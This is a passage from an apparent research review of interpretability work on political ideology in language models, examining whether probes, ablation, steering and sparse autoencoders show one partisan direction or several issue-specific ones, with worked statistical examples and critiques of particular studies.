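Tam measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first few layers the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, and from layer 14 on it was above 0.92. She chose layer 18 for her experiments because the partisan direction is stable there and enough layers remain for a change to affect the output. The AUC at that layer was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets the probe had not seen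 in training. When she asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

From layer 14 on, probes trained on different parts of the data had cosine similarities of about 0.9 or more, so the direction depends little on the sample. The model could still have other political directions. Even if it represented ten political issues separately, regressions on the same label should return nearly the same weights each time.

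Tam also tried a simpler way to find a direction, taking the difference between the average activations for Republican and Democratic tweets. Scoring the tweets along this difference of means gave an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. She infers from the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 that the partisan representation has more than one dimension.

### Why the gap in AUC does not count dimensions

A simple example produces a similar gap with no second partisan dimension. Suppose that each tweet's activation has two numbers, one for its political slant and one for how formal it is. Republican tweets are higher by 1 on both, on average. Within each party, slant has a variance of 0.25 and formality has a variance of 9, and the two are normally distributed and uncorrelated. Formality varies so much within each party that it is a very weak clue to party. The AUC of any weighted sum of the two numbers is:

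AUC = Φ(difference between party averages ÷ (√2 × standard deviation within a party))

Here Φ is again the cumulative normal function.

| Weights on slant and formality | Difference between party averages | Standard deviation within a party | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the difference of means | 2 | 3.04 | 0.68 |
| (36, 1), the best direction | 37 | 18.2 | 0.92 |
| (−1, 36), what is left without the best direction | 35 | 108 | 0.59 |

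The difference of means gives slant and formality equal weight, so the large variation in formality obscures the slant. A trained probe takes the variation into account. The best weights are proportional to the difference between the parties divided by the variance, which is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 for slant and 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11 for formality, a ratio of 36 to 1. A tweet's score with these weights contains all the information about party in its activation.

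A single direction therefore gets an AUC of 0.92 while the difference of means gets 0.68, much like Tam's 0.945 and 0.715. The gap in her data shows that activations vary a lot within each party in ways that have little to do with party. This is compatible with one partisan dimension or several. Her 0.945 also comes from a single direction, so it can't be evidence that one direction is too few.

### Removing and dissecting the partisan axis

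Tam's ablation experiments address the question more directly. Ablation removes an activation's component along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If political leaning lay entirely along one axis, removing that axis should make the model's text neutral on every subject. With the axis removed, the model completed a sentence about Senator Bernie Sanders with a plain biographical description. But it still described Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, as a step back for patients and doctors, and wrote that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis.

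Tam gives three possible explanations. Training may have spread a leftward lean throughout the model's weights instead of concentrating it on one axis, partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from other information. She adds that some topics may lie closer to the axis than others. A shared component plus issue-specific components would produce that pattern.

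Another explanation is that some partisan signal can survive ablation even if there is only one partisan dimension. In the last row of the table above, the two parties still differ after the best direction is removed, with an AUC of 0.59 instead of 0.5. This explains less easily why the remaining lean was conservative on one health policy and liberal on another. Separate issue directions fit that contrast better, but the evidence is only a few completions, and the published examples don't include the text the model would have written without intervention.

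Amplifying the axis also worked better on some subjects than on others. Steering left or right reversed the model's position on Medicare for All and a $15 minimum wage, but the completions opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way the model was steered. Left-steered text attributed the objection to a Democratic senator, while right-steered text cited medical associations.

Tam recognises that a trained probe can't distinguish one political feature from a sum of many narrower ones. To examine what makes up the axis, she trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of directions called features. Each activation could use at most 64 features from a dictionary of 32,768. A probe that used only these features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so they captured most, but not all, of the partisan signal.

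She then read the tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten most predictive features. Five features matched recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another responded to Democratic messages about voting rights and democracy. For each of these two features, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one side. A less interpretable feature of the ten responded to angry language from either party.

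A companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), provides better evidence than the gap in AUC that the partisan axis is a summary of several things. Tam measured how far individual features move an activation along the axis. At the highest steering strength, the axis itself moved the partisan score by 12 points. The feature for attacks on the administration moved it by about 1.5, and a feature for progressive advocacy moved it by about 1.3 in the opposite direction. If the steps were equally long, the features' cosine similarities with the axis are about 0.12 and −0.11. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity between −0.02 and 0.02, so both features are related to the axis, but each points mostly in a different direction.

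The features mix issues, though, much as a party's messages do. One combines taxes, immigration and energy, and another combines abortion and guns. Sparse autoencoders also split activations into narrow features by design, so finding many features doesn't rule out a single underlying scale. Measuring the angle between, for example, a feature for opposition to taxes and one for opposition to abortion would help test for such a scale.

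*The Neutral Mask* also reports that the feature that contributed most to the axis score when the model answered ordinary prompts reflected numbered lists, citations and formal phrasing, which were more common in Republican tweets. Part of the partisan axis therefore reflects format, like the formality in the worked example. On 84 test prompts, none of the five talking-point features was active in the instruction-trained model. These features describe how the model processes congressional tweets, which may differ from how it represents an issue when it answers a question.

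### One score in, one direction out

Suppose that a language model has fully separate economic and social directions, so that its activation for a politician is the pair (economic position, social position). Suppose also that every politician in the training data has the same position on both, from (−1, −1) on the left to (1, 1) on the right, and a left-right score equal to that position. A probe could predict the score perfectly from economics alone with weights (1, 0), from social issues alone with weights (0, 1), or from their average with weights (0.5, 0.5). Ridge regression will give the two nearly equal weights, because its penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the average and 1 for each of the others.

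The result looks exactly like a common left-right axis. The probe perfectly predicts the scores of new politicians whose economic and social positions match, and it works just as well on news outlets that lean the same way on every issue. Adding the direction to an activation moves the economic and social positions by the same amount, so steering along it changes text about both subjects. A model with a single political direction and a model with separate ones should therefore both produce the main findings of Kim and colleagues. The two models would differ only for a politician at (−1, 1), whom the probe would score as 0, the same as a centrist.

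In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang (2026) applied a direction learned from DW-NOMINATE to policy statements and, in models that process images, to politicians' portraits and photographs. The direction carried over, which suggests that names, statements and images have something in common. Zhang argues from this that the model has "a single, shared representational dimension of political ideology". That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because the results would look much the same if the model had several political directions that usually move together. Zhang recommends testing whether manifestos or texts on single issues reveal partly distinct dimensions.

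A left-right score can also miss political leanings that matter in practice. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models how they would vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from recent Congresses, and scaled their answers together with the legislators' real votes in two dimensions. The models were moderate on the main partisan dimension but liberal on the second, which researchers usually associate with civil rights and social justice. A monitor trained only on the first dimension would miss the liberal lean. The study measured the models' answers, not their activations, but a left-right score read from activations could hide leanings too. Kim and colleagues, for instance, averaged their probes' readings over essays on all nine subjects and got 0.05 for Llama 2. The model could have scored 0.05 on every subject, or it could have had strong leanings in opposite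 directions that nearly canceled out.

Researchers who scale roll calls can add a second dimension and check how much it improves the prediction of votes. Probing studies could similarly train a second probe on a different score and measure the angle between the two directions. Second-dimension scores already exist in DW-NOMINATE and in the European Parliament scores that Nourji used, where the second dimension concerns European integration. The European scores would probably make the better test, since the second dimension now explains little of the voting in Congress. Probing studies could instead drop politicians' overall scores and train a separate probe for each issue domain, as Hu and colleagues did.

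## How to test whether issues share a direction

To test whether two issues share a direction, researchers need examples from different sides of each issue, such as statements for and against a wealth tax and statements for and against abortion rights. They can then train a probe on one issue and apply it to the other, or estimate a direction for each issue and measure the cosine similarity between them. But probes can transfer well between issues whose directions are largely separate, and a small cosine similarity may only mean that there were too few examples. Most of the methodological research concerns other concepts, such as truth and emotion, but the same procedures work for political stances.

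### Training on one issue and testing on another

With ten issues, a researcher trains one probe per issue to separate left-wing from right-wing statements, then tests every probe on all ten. The results form a table called the transfer matrix. The diagonal entries give each probe's accuracy on new statements about its own issue, and the other 90 give its accuracy on other issues, which measures transfer. If the ten directions are perpendicular, those 90 entries will be close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If economic probes work on other economic issues but not on abortion or guns, the matrix will have blocks of high values.

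Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found blocks of this kind. They trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Probes trained on any of three factual sets also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only within their own subject.

A high diagonal alone is weak evidence. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated an untrained network with random weights, and a linear probe recovered the two input variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. Researchers can therefore run the same probes on an untrained copy of the language model, in addition to shuffling the labels as Kim and colleagues did.

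The AUC is a better measure than accuracy of whether a direction transfers to a new issue, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off between left and right, which may be wrong for the new issue if, for example, all statements about abortion score higher than statements about tax. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shifted every score in a constructed data set by the same amount. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, but the AUC did not change. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the direction transfers with its sign reversed.

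### How much transfer a shared component produces

The split into shared and issue-specific components shows what to expect from these tests. Suppose that

issue direction = *a* × shared + *b* × specific

where the shared vector and the issues' specific vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two issue directions then overlap only in their shared parts, so their cosine similarity is *a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²).

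Suppose also that right-wing statements on an issue lie at plus its direction and left-wing ones at minus its direction, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension. If the researcher knows the directions exactly, a probe's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ(length of the tested issue's direction × cosine similarity ÷ σ)

The cosine similarity is between the probe's direction and the tested issue's direction, so it is 1 when a probe is tested on its own issue. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for a probe trained to tell squares from circles among red shapes and tested on blue ones.

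| *a*, *b* and σ | Cosine similarity | Accuracy within an issue | Accuracy on another issue | Accuracy on a tenth issue after training on nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 97% |
| 1, 2 and 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 67% | 80% |
| 1, 2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |

In the first row, a probe trained on taxation is right 92% of the time on abortion, although the two issues' directions are 60 degrees apart. The last two rows have identical directions, but transfer is 67% in one and 98.7% in the other because the noise differs. High transfer therefore shows that issues have something in common, but not that they lie along a single direction.

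In real models, too, probes can transfer well despite low cosine similarity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity close to zero. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) infers a shared direction from good transfer and moderate cosine similarities across 16 data sets. The inference is reasonable, but each data set's direction could also have a large component of its own. Probes for grammatical errors show signs of both a shared component and specific ones. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), they worked across different kinds of error but were on average 7% to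 14% more accurate on the kind they were trained on.

The last column of the table shows the leave-one-issue-out test, which trains a probe on all issues but one and tests it on the one left out. Averaging over nine issues dilutes their specific components, so transfer rises from 67% to 80% in the second row. With more training issues, it would approach 84%, the accuracy of the shared component alone. The remaining gap to 98.7% is due to the specific component of the tested issue.

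A probe trained on all the issues, including the tested one, can do well even if the issues share no direction. Suppose four issues have perpendicular directions of length 2, with noise of 0.5. A probe trained on one issue is then right 50% of the time on the other three, but a probe along the sum of the four directions is right 97.7% of the time on all four. On a fifth perpendicular issue, that probe would be right 50% of the time.

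This matters for a disagreement about truth probes. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying did well on each one, and concluded that a general direction exists. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven question sets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and concluded that the directions are nearly perpendicular. A sum of separate directions could produce both results, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be such a sum. Testing on a left-out question set is more informative. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on every set. It also fell short when they let the probe use any weighted sum of the other six sets' probes.

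Removing the shared component is a more direct test for issue-specific components. In the first two rows of the table, accuracy within an issue would stay at 97.7%, while transfer would fall to 50%. If the shared direction were the only one, accuracy within an issue would also fall to 50%. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on truth. They repeatedly trained a probe on all domains together and removed its direction, did the same for groups of domains, and then trained new probes on each domain. These new probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. A single removal would not be enough, as the example of slant and formality showed.

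### Measuring angles between issues

The simplest estimate of an issue's direction is the difference of means between right-wing and left-wing statements. The subtraction removes what all the activations have in common. Suppose a right-wing statement has the activation (1, 10) and a left-wing one has (−1, 10). Their first numbers are opposite, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because they share the 10. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, compared the numbers that an emotion classifier computed for different recordings. Even unrelated recordings had a cosine similarity of 0.713 until Kuli subtracted the average.

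The result can also depend on which activations researchers subtract. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) used one model and the same 1,255 questions to estimate directions for four values in climate debates, such as social justice and concern for future generations. Directions from probes that detected whether a question involved a value had cosine similarities below 0.20. Directions from comparing prompts that stressed a value with neutral prompts had similarities of 0.70 to 0.85. The methods measure different things, and the second set of directions probably also includes whatever distinguishes any prompt with a strong viewpoint from a neutral one. For political issues, subtracting a left-wing persona's activations from a right-wing persona's would cancel much of what strong viewpoints have in common.

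Cosine similarity predicts transfer much better when it is weighted by how much the test data vary along each direction. Ying and colleagues found that the weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted version is mathematically the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. In the last row of the table, it would be 0.92, while the ordinary cosine is 0.2. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether two probes give similar answers from whether their weights point the same way. The weighted cosine is a good measure of the first, but a high value is not evidence that the underlying directions coincide.

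### What principal components can show

Principal component analysis summarises all the angles at once. If *K* issue directions have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity *r*, with *r* above 0, the first component points along their sum and holds this share of their total variation:

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

For ten issues with *r* at 0.5 between every pair, the first component accounts for 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55%, of the total. Its share is 28% when *r* is 0.2 and 10% when the directions are perpendicular. The same formula works for survey correlations, although these are calculated across people's answers and not between directions in a model. Ten survey questions that all correlate at 0.2 would also have a first component of 28%.

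A large first component does not rule out a large second one. In the example where the first component accounts for 55%, each of the other nine accounts for 5%. But if five issues are economic and five are social, with cosine similarities of 0.8 within each group and 0.26 between the groups, the first component still accounts for 55%, while the second, which separates economic from social issues, accounts for 29%. Researchers should therefore report the second component and the full matrix of cosine similarities as well as the first component.

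Kuli's results are a small example of this. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were close together, and the direction for sadness was far from all three. The first component of the four directions accounted for 61% to 64% of their variation, which is also what the formula would give if every pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

Standard PCA software can also remove the component that researchers are looking for, because it usually subtracts the average of the data first. If each issue direction is one data point, that average is mostly the shared component, and subtracting it lowers the first component's share in the ten-issue example from 55% to 11%. The resulting directions have cosine similarities of −0.11, which could look like weak opposition between issues but only reflects the subtraction. Kuli avoided this problem by analysing the directions without subtracting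 their average.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a component that runs from left to right in one analysis may run from right to left in another. Researchers can fix the sign with a few statements that are clearly left-wing or right-wing. The components may also rotate, so one analysis might produce an economic and a social axis and another their sum and difference, although both pairs describe the same plane.

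Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, dealt with such rotations by comparing whole subspaces. They used pairs of opposite words to estimate 32 directions for contrasts such as soft-hard and beautiful-ugly. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variation in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with the 9.4% expected if the directions were perpendicular. Individual components did not always match those from a survey of human ratings, but the three-dimensional subspaces were similar. Two subspaces built from only a few directions will overlap somewhat by chance, so a comparison for ten political issues would need a baseline with shuffled issue labels.

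All these methods assume that the difference between left and right lies along a straight line within each issue. But some features need more than one dimension, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) note in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, citing work by Engels and colleagues. For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle. A probe trained only on strongly left-wing and right-wing statements would not show whether moderate ones lie between them or off to one side, so the test data should include moderate statements.

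### Noise and chance levels

Researchers estimate directions from a limited number of statements, and the resulting noise pulls measured cosine similarities closer to zero. In the first row of the table, the true cosine similarity between taxation and abortion is 0.5. If activations have 4,096 numbers and researchers use 100 statements on each side of each issue, the measured similarity would average only about 0.14. Anyone who took this figure at face value would wrongly conclude that the issues have little in common.

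Psychologists developed a correction for this problem, and Varshney gives a version for directions. The researcher splits the statements on each issue into two halves, estimates the direction from each half, and measures the cosine similarity *h* between the two estimates. Then:

reliability = 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

corrected cosine = measured cosine ÷ √(reliability for issue 1 × reliability for issue 2)

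With 768 statements on each side, the two halves would agree at about 0.6 for each issue, so the reliability of the full estimates is 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75. The measured cosine similarity between the issues would be about 0.375, and dividing it by 0.75 recovers the true value of 0.5. The number of statements needed depends on how strongly the two sides differ. In Varshney's comparison of harmful and harmless prompts in a small Qwen model, estimates from separate halves would agree at 0.98 or more with only 256 prompts of each kind.

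Several recent studies use these checks. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same formulas to correlations between language models, to show that noise alone doesn't explain why they are close to zero. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine similarity between two directions with the agreement between halves instead of with 1. But the correction fails when reliability is very low. In the simulations from *Measured or Real?* (2026), the product of the estimated reliabilities was often zero or less, so there was no valid corrected value. The only good solution then is to collect more statements.

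The correction also assumes that the errors for the two issues are independent. If the same people write the statements on taxation and abortion, their style may make the directions look more alike. Kuli tested this by estimating one emotion's direction from half of the speakers and another's from the other half. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers. Even across different speakers, the directions for anger and surprise had a cosine similarity of 0.60, barely less than the 0.65 between two estimates of the anger direction. Researchers studying political issues could use different writers and templates for each issue.

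A cosine similarity between two issue directions is meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, cosine similarities average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √4,096, or about 0.016. Ten issues form 45 pairs, and the largest absolute value among 45 chance similarities would typically be around 0.04. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports values of up to 0.154 between data sets. The directions are nearly perpendicular, as the paper says, but 0.154 is still almost ten times the standard deviation for random directions.

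The figure of 0.016 is probably too low for real activations, because they vary mostly along far fewer dimensions than the full space has. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 0.154 would be unremarkable. A better baseline comes from repeatedly shuffling the left and right labels within each issue and re-estimating the directions each time.

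### Topic words, tone and agreement

The direction may reflect something other than stance, and better estimates won't fix that. Right-wing statements on taxes and on guns may both use the word "freedom", and a probe that picked up the word would transfer between the two issues. Left-wing statements might also be angrier in one collection of texts, or support a proposal more often than they oppose it.

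A classifier that uses only word frequencies is a useful comparison for a probe. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained probes to tell moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. On questions from the same templates as the training data, the probe was right every time, but so were two word-frequency classifiers. On 32 newly written questions, the probe scored 59% (19 correct), the word-frequency classifiers 50% and 44%, and a simple list of keywords 75%. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The test is therefore weak evidence that the probe had learned more than wording. For political issues, researchers can compute the whole transfer matrix for a word-frequency classifier too and check how much better the probes do.

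Measuring how many words the issues share is less convincing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that texts in different domains shared at most 17% of their words, and concluded that vocabulary didn't explain why its probe transferred. But a few shared words may be enough for a probe to transfer if they are strongly associated with one side.

A balanced design can control for tone and agreement. Shi paired both kinds of moral question with equal numbers of permissive and prohibitive judgments. In Qwen 2.5 7B, scores along one direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the judgment, while scores along another correlated at 0.02 with the kind of question and 0.86 with the judgment. A political version for taxation would need four statements: the government should raise taxes on the rich, shouldn't cut them, should cut them, and shouldn't raise them. The first two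 are left-wing and the last two right-wing, and each side has one statement for a change and one against. Subtracting the left-wing average from the right-wing average then largely cancels the effect of agreement. Writing a calm and an angry version of each statement would do the same for tone.

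## Separate directions for economic, social, foreign-policy and identity issues

Hu and colleagues probably made the most direct attempt so far to find separate political directions inside language models. They trained accurate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and societal issues, so each kind of issue has a readable direction. Their evidence that these directions are separate from one another is much weaker. The directions are probably not identical, but nobody has reliably measured how much they overlap.

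### Four domains and about 10,000 statements

The four domains come from 8values, an online political quiz. For each side of each domain, Hu and colleagues compiled 10 to 16 keywords. The list for economic equality included "progressive tax" and "planned economy", and the list for the market included "flat tax" and "deregulation". They then collected 970 headlines on 17 topics from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news outlets, and had GPT-4o comment on them from the left and from the right. For a headline about stocks soaring while people remained gloomy about the economy, the left-leaning comment called for stronger government intervention, and the right-leaning one called for lower taxes and a flat tax.

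The researchers ran the statements through eight open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer and estimated each domain's direction with a linear probe, the difference of means, and a method they call RepE, which takes the first principal component across the pairs of left and right statements.

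The table shows how often each method distinguished left from right on statements set aside for testing, averaged over the eight models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Domain | Linear probe | Difference of means | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (equality or market) | 97% | 89% | 66% |
| Diplomatic (globe or nation) | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| Civil (liberty or authority) | 89% | 73% | 60% |
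| Societal (progress or tradition) | 94% | 79% | 60% |

These figures slightly overstate accuracy because each one comes from the best-performing layer. Still, the linear probes were accurate in every domain and model, and in Llama3-8B they did well from the middle layers onward. RepE was much less reliable. Its average accuracy was between 50% and 54% in four of the eight models, so its vectors in those models contain almost no information about stance.

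High accuracy within a domain could come from one common direction, four separate ones or anything in between. It may also partly reflect vocabulary. GPT-4o used the keywords in its comments, such as the flat tax in the example, and wrote the test statements from the same lists, so a classifier that only counted words might do nearly as well.

### Are the directions disentangled?

Hu and colleagues tested whether the domains were separate by measuring the cosine similarities between the domains' vectors. They call the vectors disentangled if vectors from the same domain are strongly related and vectors from different domains only weakly related. In their main example, which uses RepE vectors from Llama3-8B, the cosine similarity between economic equality (left-leaning) and civil authority (right-leaning) was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that the model mixes up left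 and right concepts in its early layers and that the vectors distinguish them in its later ones.

The value at layer 8 is hard to interpret. Activations for left and right statements largely overlap in the early layers, and RepE finds the direction of greatest variation without using the left and right labels. It may have found the same non-political property in both domains, such as the length of the statements. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and labels can fix it only if the component separates the two sides. If one of the two signs was wrong, the equality direction was actually close to the liberty direction, and the model's representations did not mix up left and right.

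The similarity may also have been real but reflect something other than left and right. "Regulation" is on the keyword lists for both equality and authority, so GPT-4o may have written similar arguments for government control in both domains. A plot of layer 20 in the same model shows statements for the market, the opposite of equality, mixed with statements for liberty, the opposite of authority. Both results would make sense if the model represented how much the state should control, because equality and authority would then be on one side and the market and liberty on the other.

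The published example is also hard to check. In one place the text describes tradition and authority as left-leaning, although both are right-leaning in the scheme. The figure in the version from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence labels liberty, progress, authority and tradition, but not equality.

The value at layer 28 is more useful, because stance is easier to read in the later layers. By default, Hu and colleagues treat a domain's right-leaning vector as the opposite of its left-leaning one, so a similarity of −0.17 between equality and authority means 0.17 between equality and liberty, the two left-leaning sides. If each domain's direction is a shared component plus a specific one, the specific component would be about 2.2 times as long as the shared one. But the 0.17 might be chance. It is ten times the standard deviation for random directions in 4,096 dimensions,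 but less than twice the standard deviation if the activations vary along only about 100. Shuffling the labels would help show whether the similarity is chance, but the researchers report no such baseline.

The way they built the data could have raised or lowered the similarities. They assumed that the domains don't overlap and gave each one its own keywords, and different vocabulary makes directions look more separate than the underlying stances are. But they also prompted GPT-4o to pretend to be a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant, which may have made all the left-leaning statements sound alike. The domains also overlap in the statements themselves. A right-leaning civil statement about an anti-abortion march appeals to "moral clarity", which sounds like tradition, and a left-leaning societal statement about gender identity appeals to civil liberties.

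Even with these problems, the result at layer 28 is reasonable evidence against a single common direction in that model. If economic and civil statements differed along the same line, the similarity should be close to 1 or −1. Noise would move it toward 0, but with roughly a thousand statements on each side of each domain, noise alone is unlikely to move it as far as 0.17. This argument covers one pair of domains in one model, and it does not show that the two domains have nothing in common.

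### One probe for all domains

Hu and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish left from right regardless of domain. It did fairly well on statements like those in its training data. This result fits every hypothesis, because such a probe can succeed even if the domains share no direction, as the example with four perpendicular directions showed.

They next tried the probes on new statements from the 8values questionnaire and from an AllSides quiz about readers' own bias. The new set is not fully independent of the training data, because the training keywords come from the same 8values scheme. In Llama3-8B, they tested each domain's probe on new statements from its own domain and then on the whole new set, most of which belongs to the other three domains. The second test is the closest one in the literature to a test of transfer between political issues. They report that the domain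 probes remained accurate while the single-axis probe became less accurate, but they describe the two tests together and give the details only in a figure.

The table gives the transfer that the formulas predict when the new set has equally many statements from each domain. In the first row, the four directions are perpendicular, with length 2 and noise of 0.5. In the second, each direction has a shared component and a domain-specific component, both of length 1, and the noise is the same.

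| Directions of the four domains | Domain probe on its own domain | Domain probe on the whole set | Single-axis probe on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 100% | 62% | 98% |
| Half shared, half specific | 99.8% | 94% | 99% |

If the domain probes were accurate on the whole set, the domains must share a good deal, because perpendicular directions would limit each probe to about 62% accuracy. The test that Hu and colleagues use to show the advantage of separate vectors would then be evidence that those vectors share a component.

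The single-axis probe's poor result is more puzzling. A domain probe should do slightly better within its own domain, but the single-axis probe should do better on the whole set under either geometry. If it did worse there, the cause was probably something other than the angles between domains. For example, its cut-off between left and right may have been wrong for the shorter quiz statements. Also reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would be a simple way to check.

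### Left, centre and right within each facet

*Ideology as a Problem* avoids some of these difficulties by using MITweet, a collection of tweets written by people. Annotators labelled the tweets as left, centre or right on twelve facets of politics, such as migration, military force and the relation between church and state. With the centre label, researchers can check whether moderate positions lie between left and right.

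They roughly did in the separate analyses of globalisation and the economy described earlier, at layer 28 of both Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Centre tweets also formed a dense band at right angles to the dominant direction, so they differed from one another in something besides left and right.

The study concludes that political facets have a low-dimensional structure, but it illustrates this with only two of the twelve and does not report whether their directions coincide. Researchers could next project the globalisation tweets onto the economy's dominant direction and check whether left, centre and right stay in order. Comparing the directions of all twelve facets would require 66 pairwise cosine similarities.

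The study's main experiment doesn't show whether the models use one political direction or several, either. Qwen labelled almost every tweet as left-leaning when asked directly, so the researchers trained a small correction that estimates a left-right tendency from the activations and adjusts the model's answer. Across the twelve facets, accuracy rose from 47% to 67% in Llama and from 45% to 66% in Qwen. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers used one correction for all the facets or a separate one for each. Even if they used one, its training data included every facet, so the improvement could come from a sum of separate directions.

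### The evidence for each domain

Economic issues have the best coverage. The linear probes of Hu and colleagues averaged 97%, and they also used the economic direction to steer Mistral-7B. When they asked the model about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth, it challenged the idea if steered left and called inheritance "a fantastic way" to pass on assets if steered right. Some answers about healthcare were hard to steer. The researchers suspect that using mostly American news stories tied the economic direction to American arguments, in which private healthcare is normal. Most of Tam's published examples are also economic, including public health insurance and the minimum wage. It is therefore fairly clear that models represent economic left and right, but much less clear how that direction relates to the others.

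Civil issues were the hardest for all three methods. One reason may be that the domain is broad, with the longest keyword lists and subjects ranging from checks and balances to abortion. Another may be that liberty and authority don't match the usual American left-right divide very well. Hu and colleagues put censorship and regulation on the right, but American conservatives often campaign against both. If so, a general left-right direction would help little with civil issues.

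Two steering results also suggest that a single left-right axis does not fit every issue. One is the weaker effect of Kim and colleagues' steering on essays about free speech. The other comes from Tam's steering of Llama 3.1 on adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea that mostly Democrats supported. The left-steered text described the idea as a grave threat to democracy. The right-steered text first described it as a power grab by Donald Trump and then argued that a larger court would be constitutional. This is only one prompt, and the text is muddled, but the result is nearly the reverse of what steering along a partisan axis should produce.

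The diplomatic probes were the most accurate of all, at 98%, but the diplomatic domain includes immigration and border control along with diplomacy, sovereignty and military strength. The researchers' example is a headline about two US agencies cooperating to find unauthorised immigrants. A probe could do well in this domain mainly by recognising positions on immigration, so its accuracy is little evidence of how models represent foreign-policy issues such as alliances, wars or aid.

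Other work on foreign policy is sparse. In *Ideology as a Problem*, military force and diplomatic strategy were among the five facets on which Llama did worst. Performance was measured by F1 score, which is 1 for perfect labels and penalises a model that always gives the same label. The correction raised the score from 0.14 to 0.42 for military force and from 0.48 to 0.59 for diplomatic strategy, so some of the information was in the activations but missing from the answers. Tam's 150 test prompts included international affairs, but none of the five published examples concerns them. Kim and colleagues' nine subjects did not include foreign policy.

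*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave models the 8values quiz after framing the conversation with different political viewpoints. The framings moved the answers much less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three. This may be because models connect foreign policy less closely with the rest of politics, or because the framings had little to do with the quiz's foreign-policy questions. The study did not examine activations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

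Identity issues are the least clear of the four, partly because there is no agreement on which issues belong in the category. The nearest domain in Hu and colleagues is the societal one, where probes averaged 94%. It contrasts progress with tradition. Its example keywords include "science", "technology" and "religion", but none concerns race. One of its headlines is about Iowa removing gender identity from its civil rights code. A direction learned from this mixture could reflect attitudes to religion or scientific progress as much as attitudes to gender.

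Studies also classify the same issues differently. Hu and colleagues put immigration under foreign policy. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), which fine-tuned models with one domain held out at a time, groups immigration with culture and identity. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a study of survey questions, tags immigration and abortion separately but gives race and gender a shared tag. MITweet has a facet for migration, but in *Ideology as a Problem*, a tweet demanding stronger border control has the same facet label as one defending equal marriage rights.

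These choices affect the results. Suppose a model represents immigration and race in much the same way. Its foreign-policy and identity directions will look similar if researchers count immigration as a foreign-policy issue, and more separate if they count it as an identity issue. Researchers could avoid this by first estimating a direction for each narrow issue, then grouping the issues by how similar their directions are.

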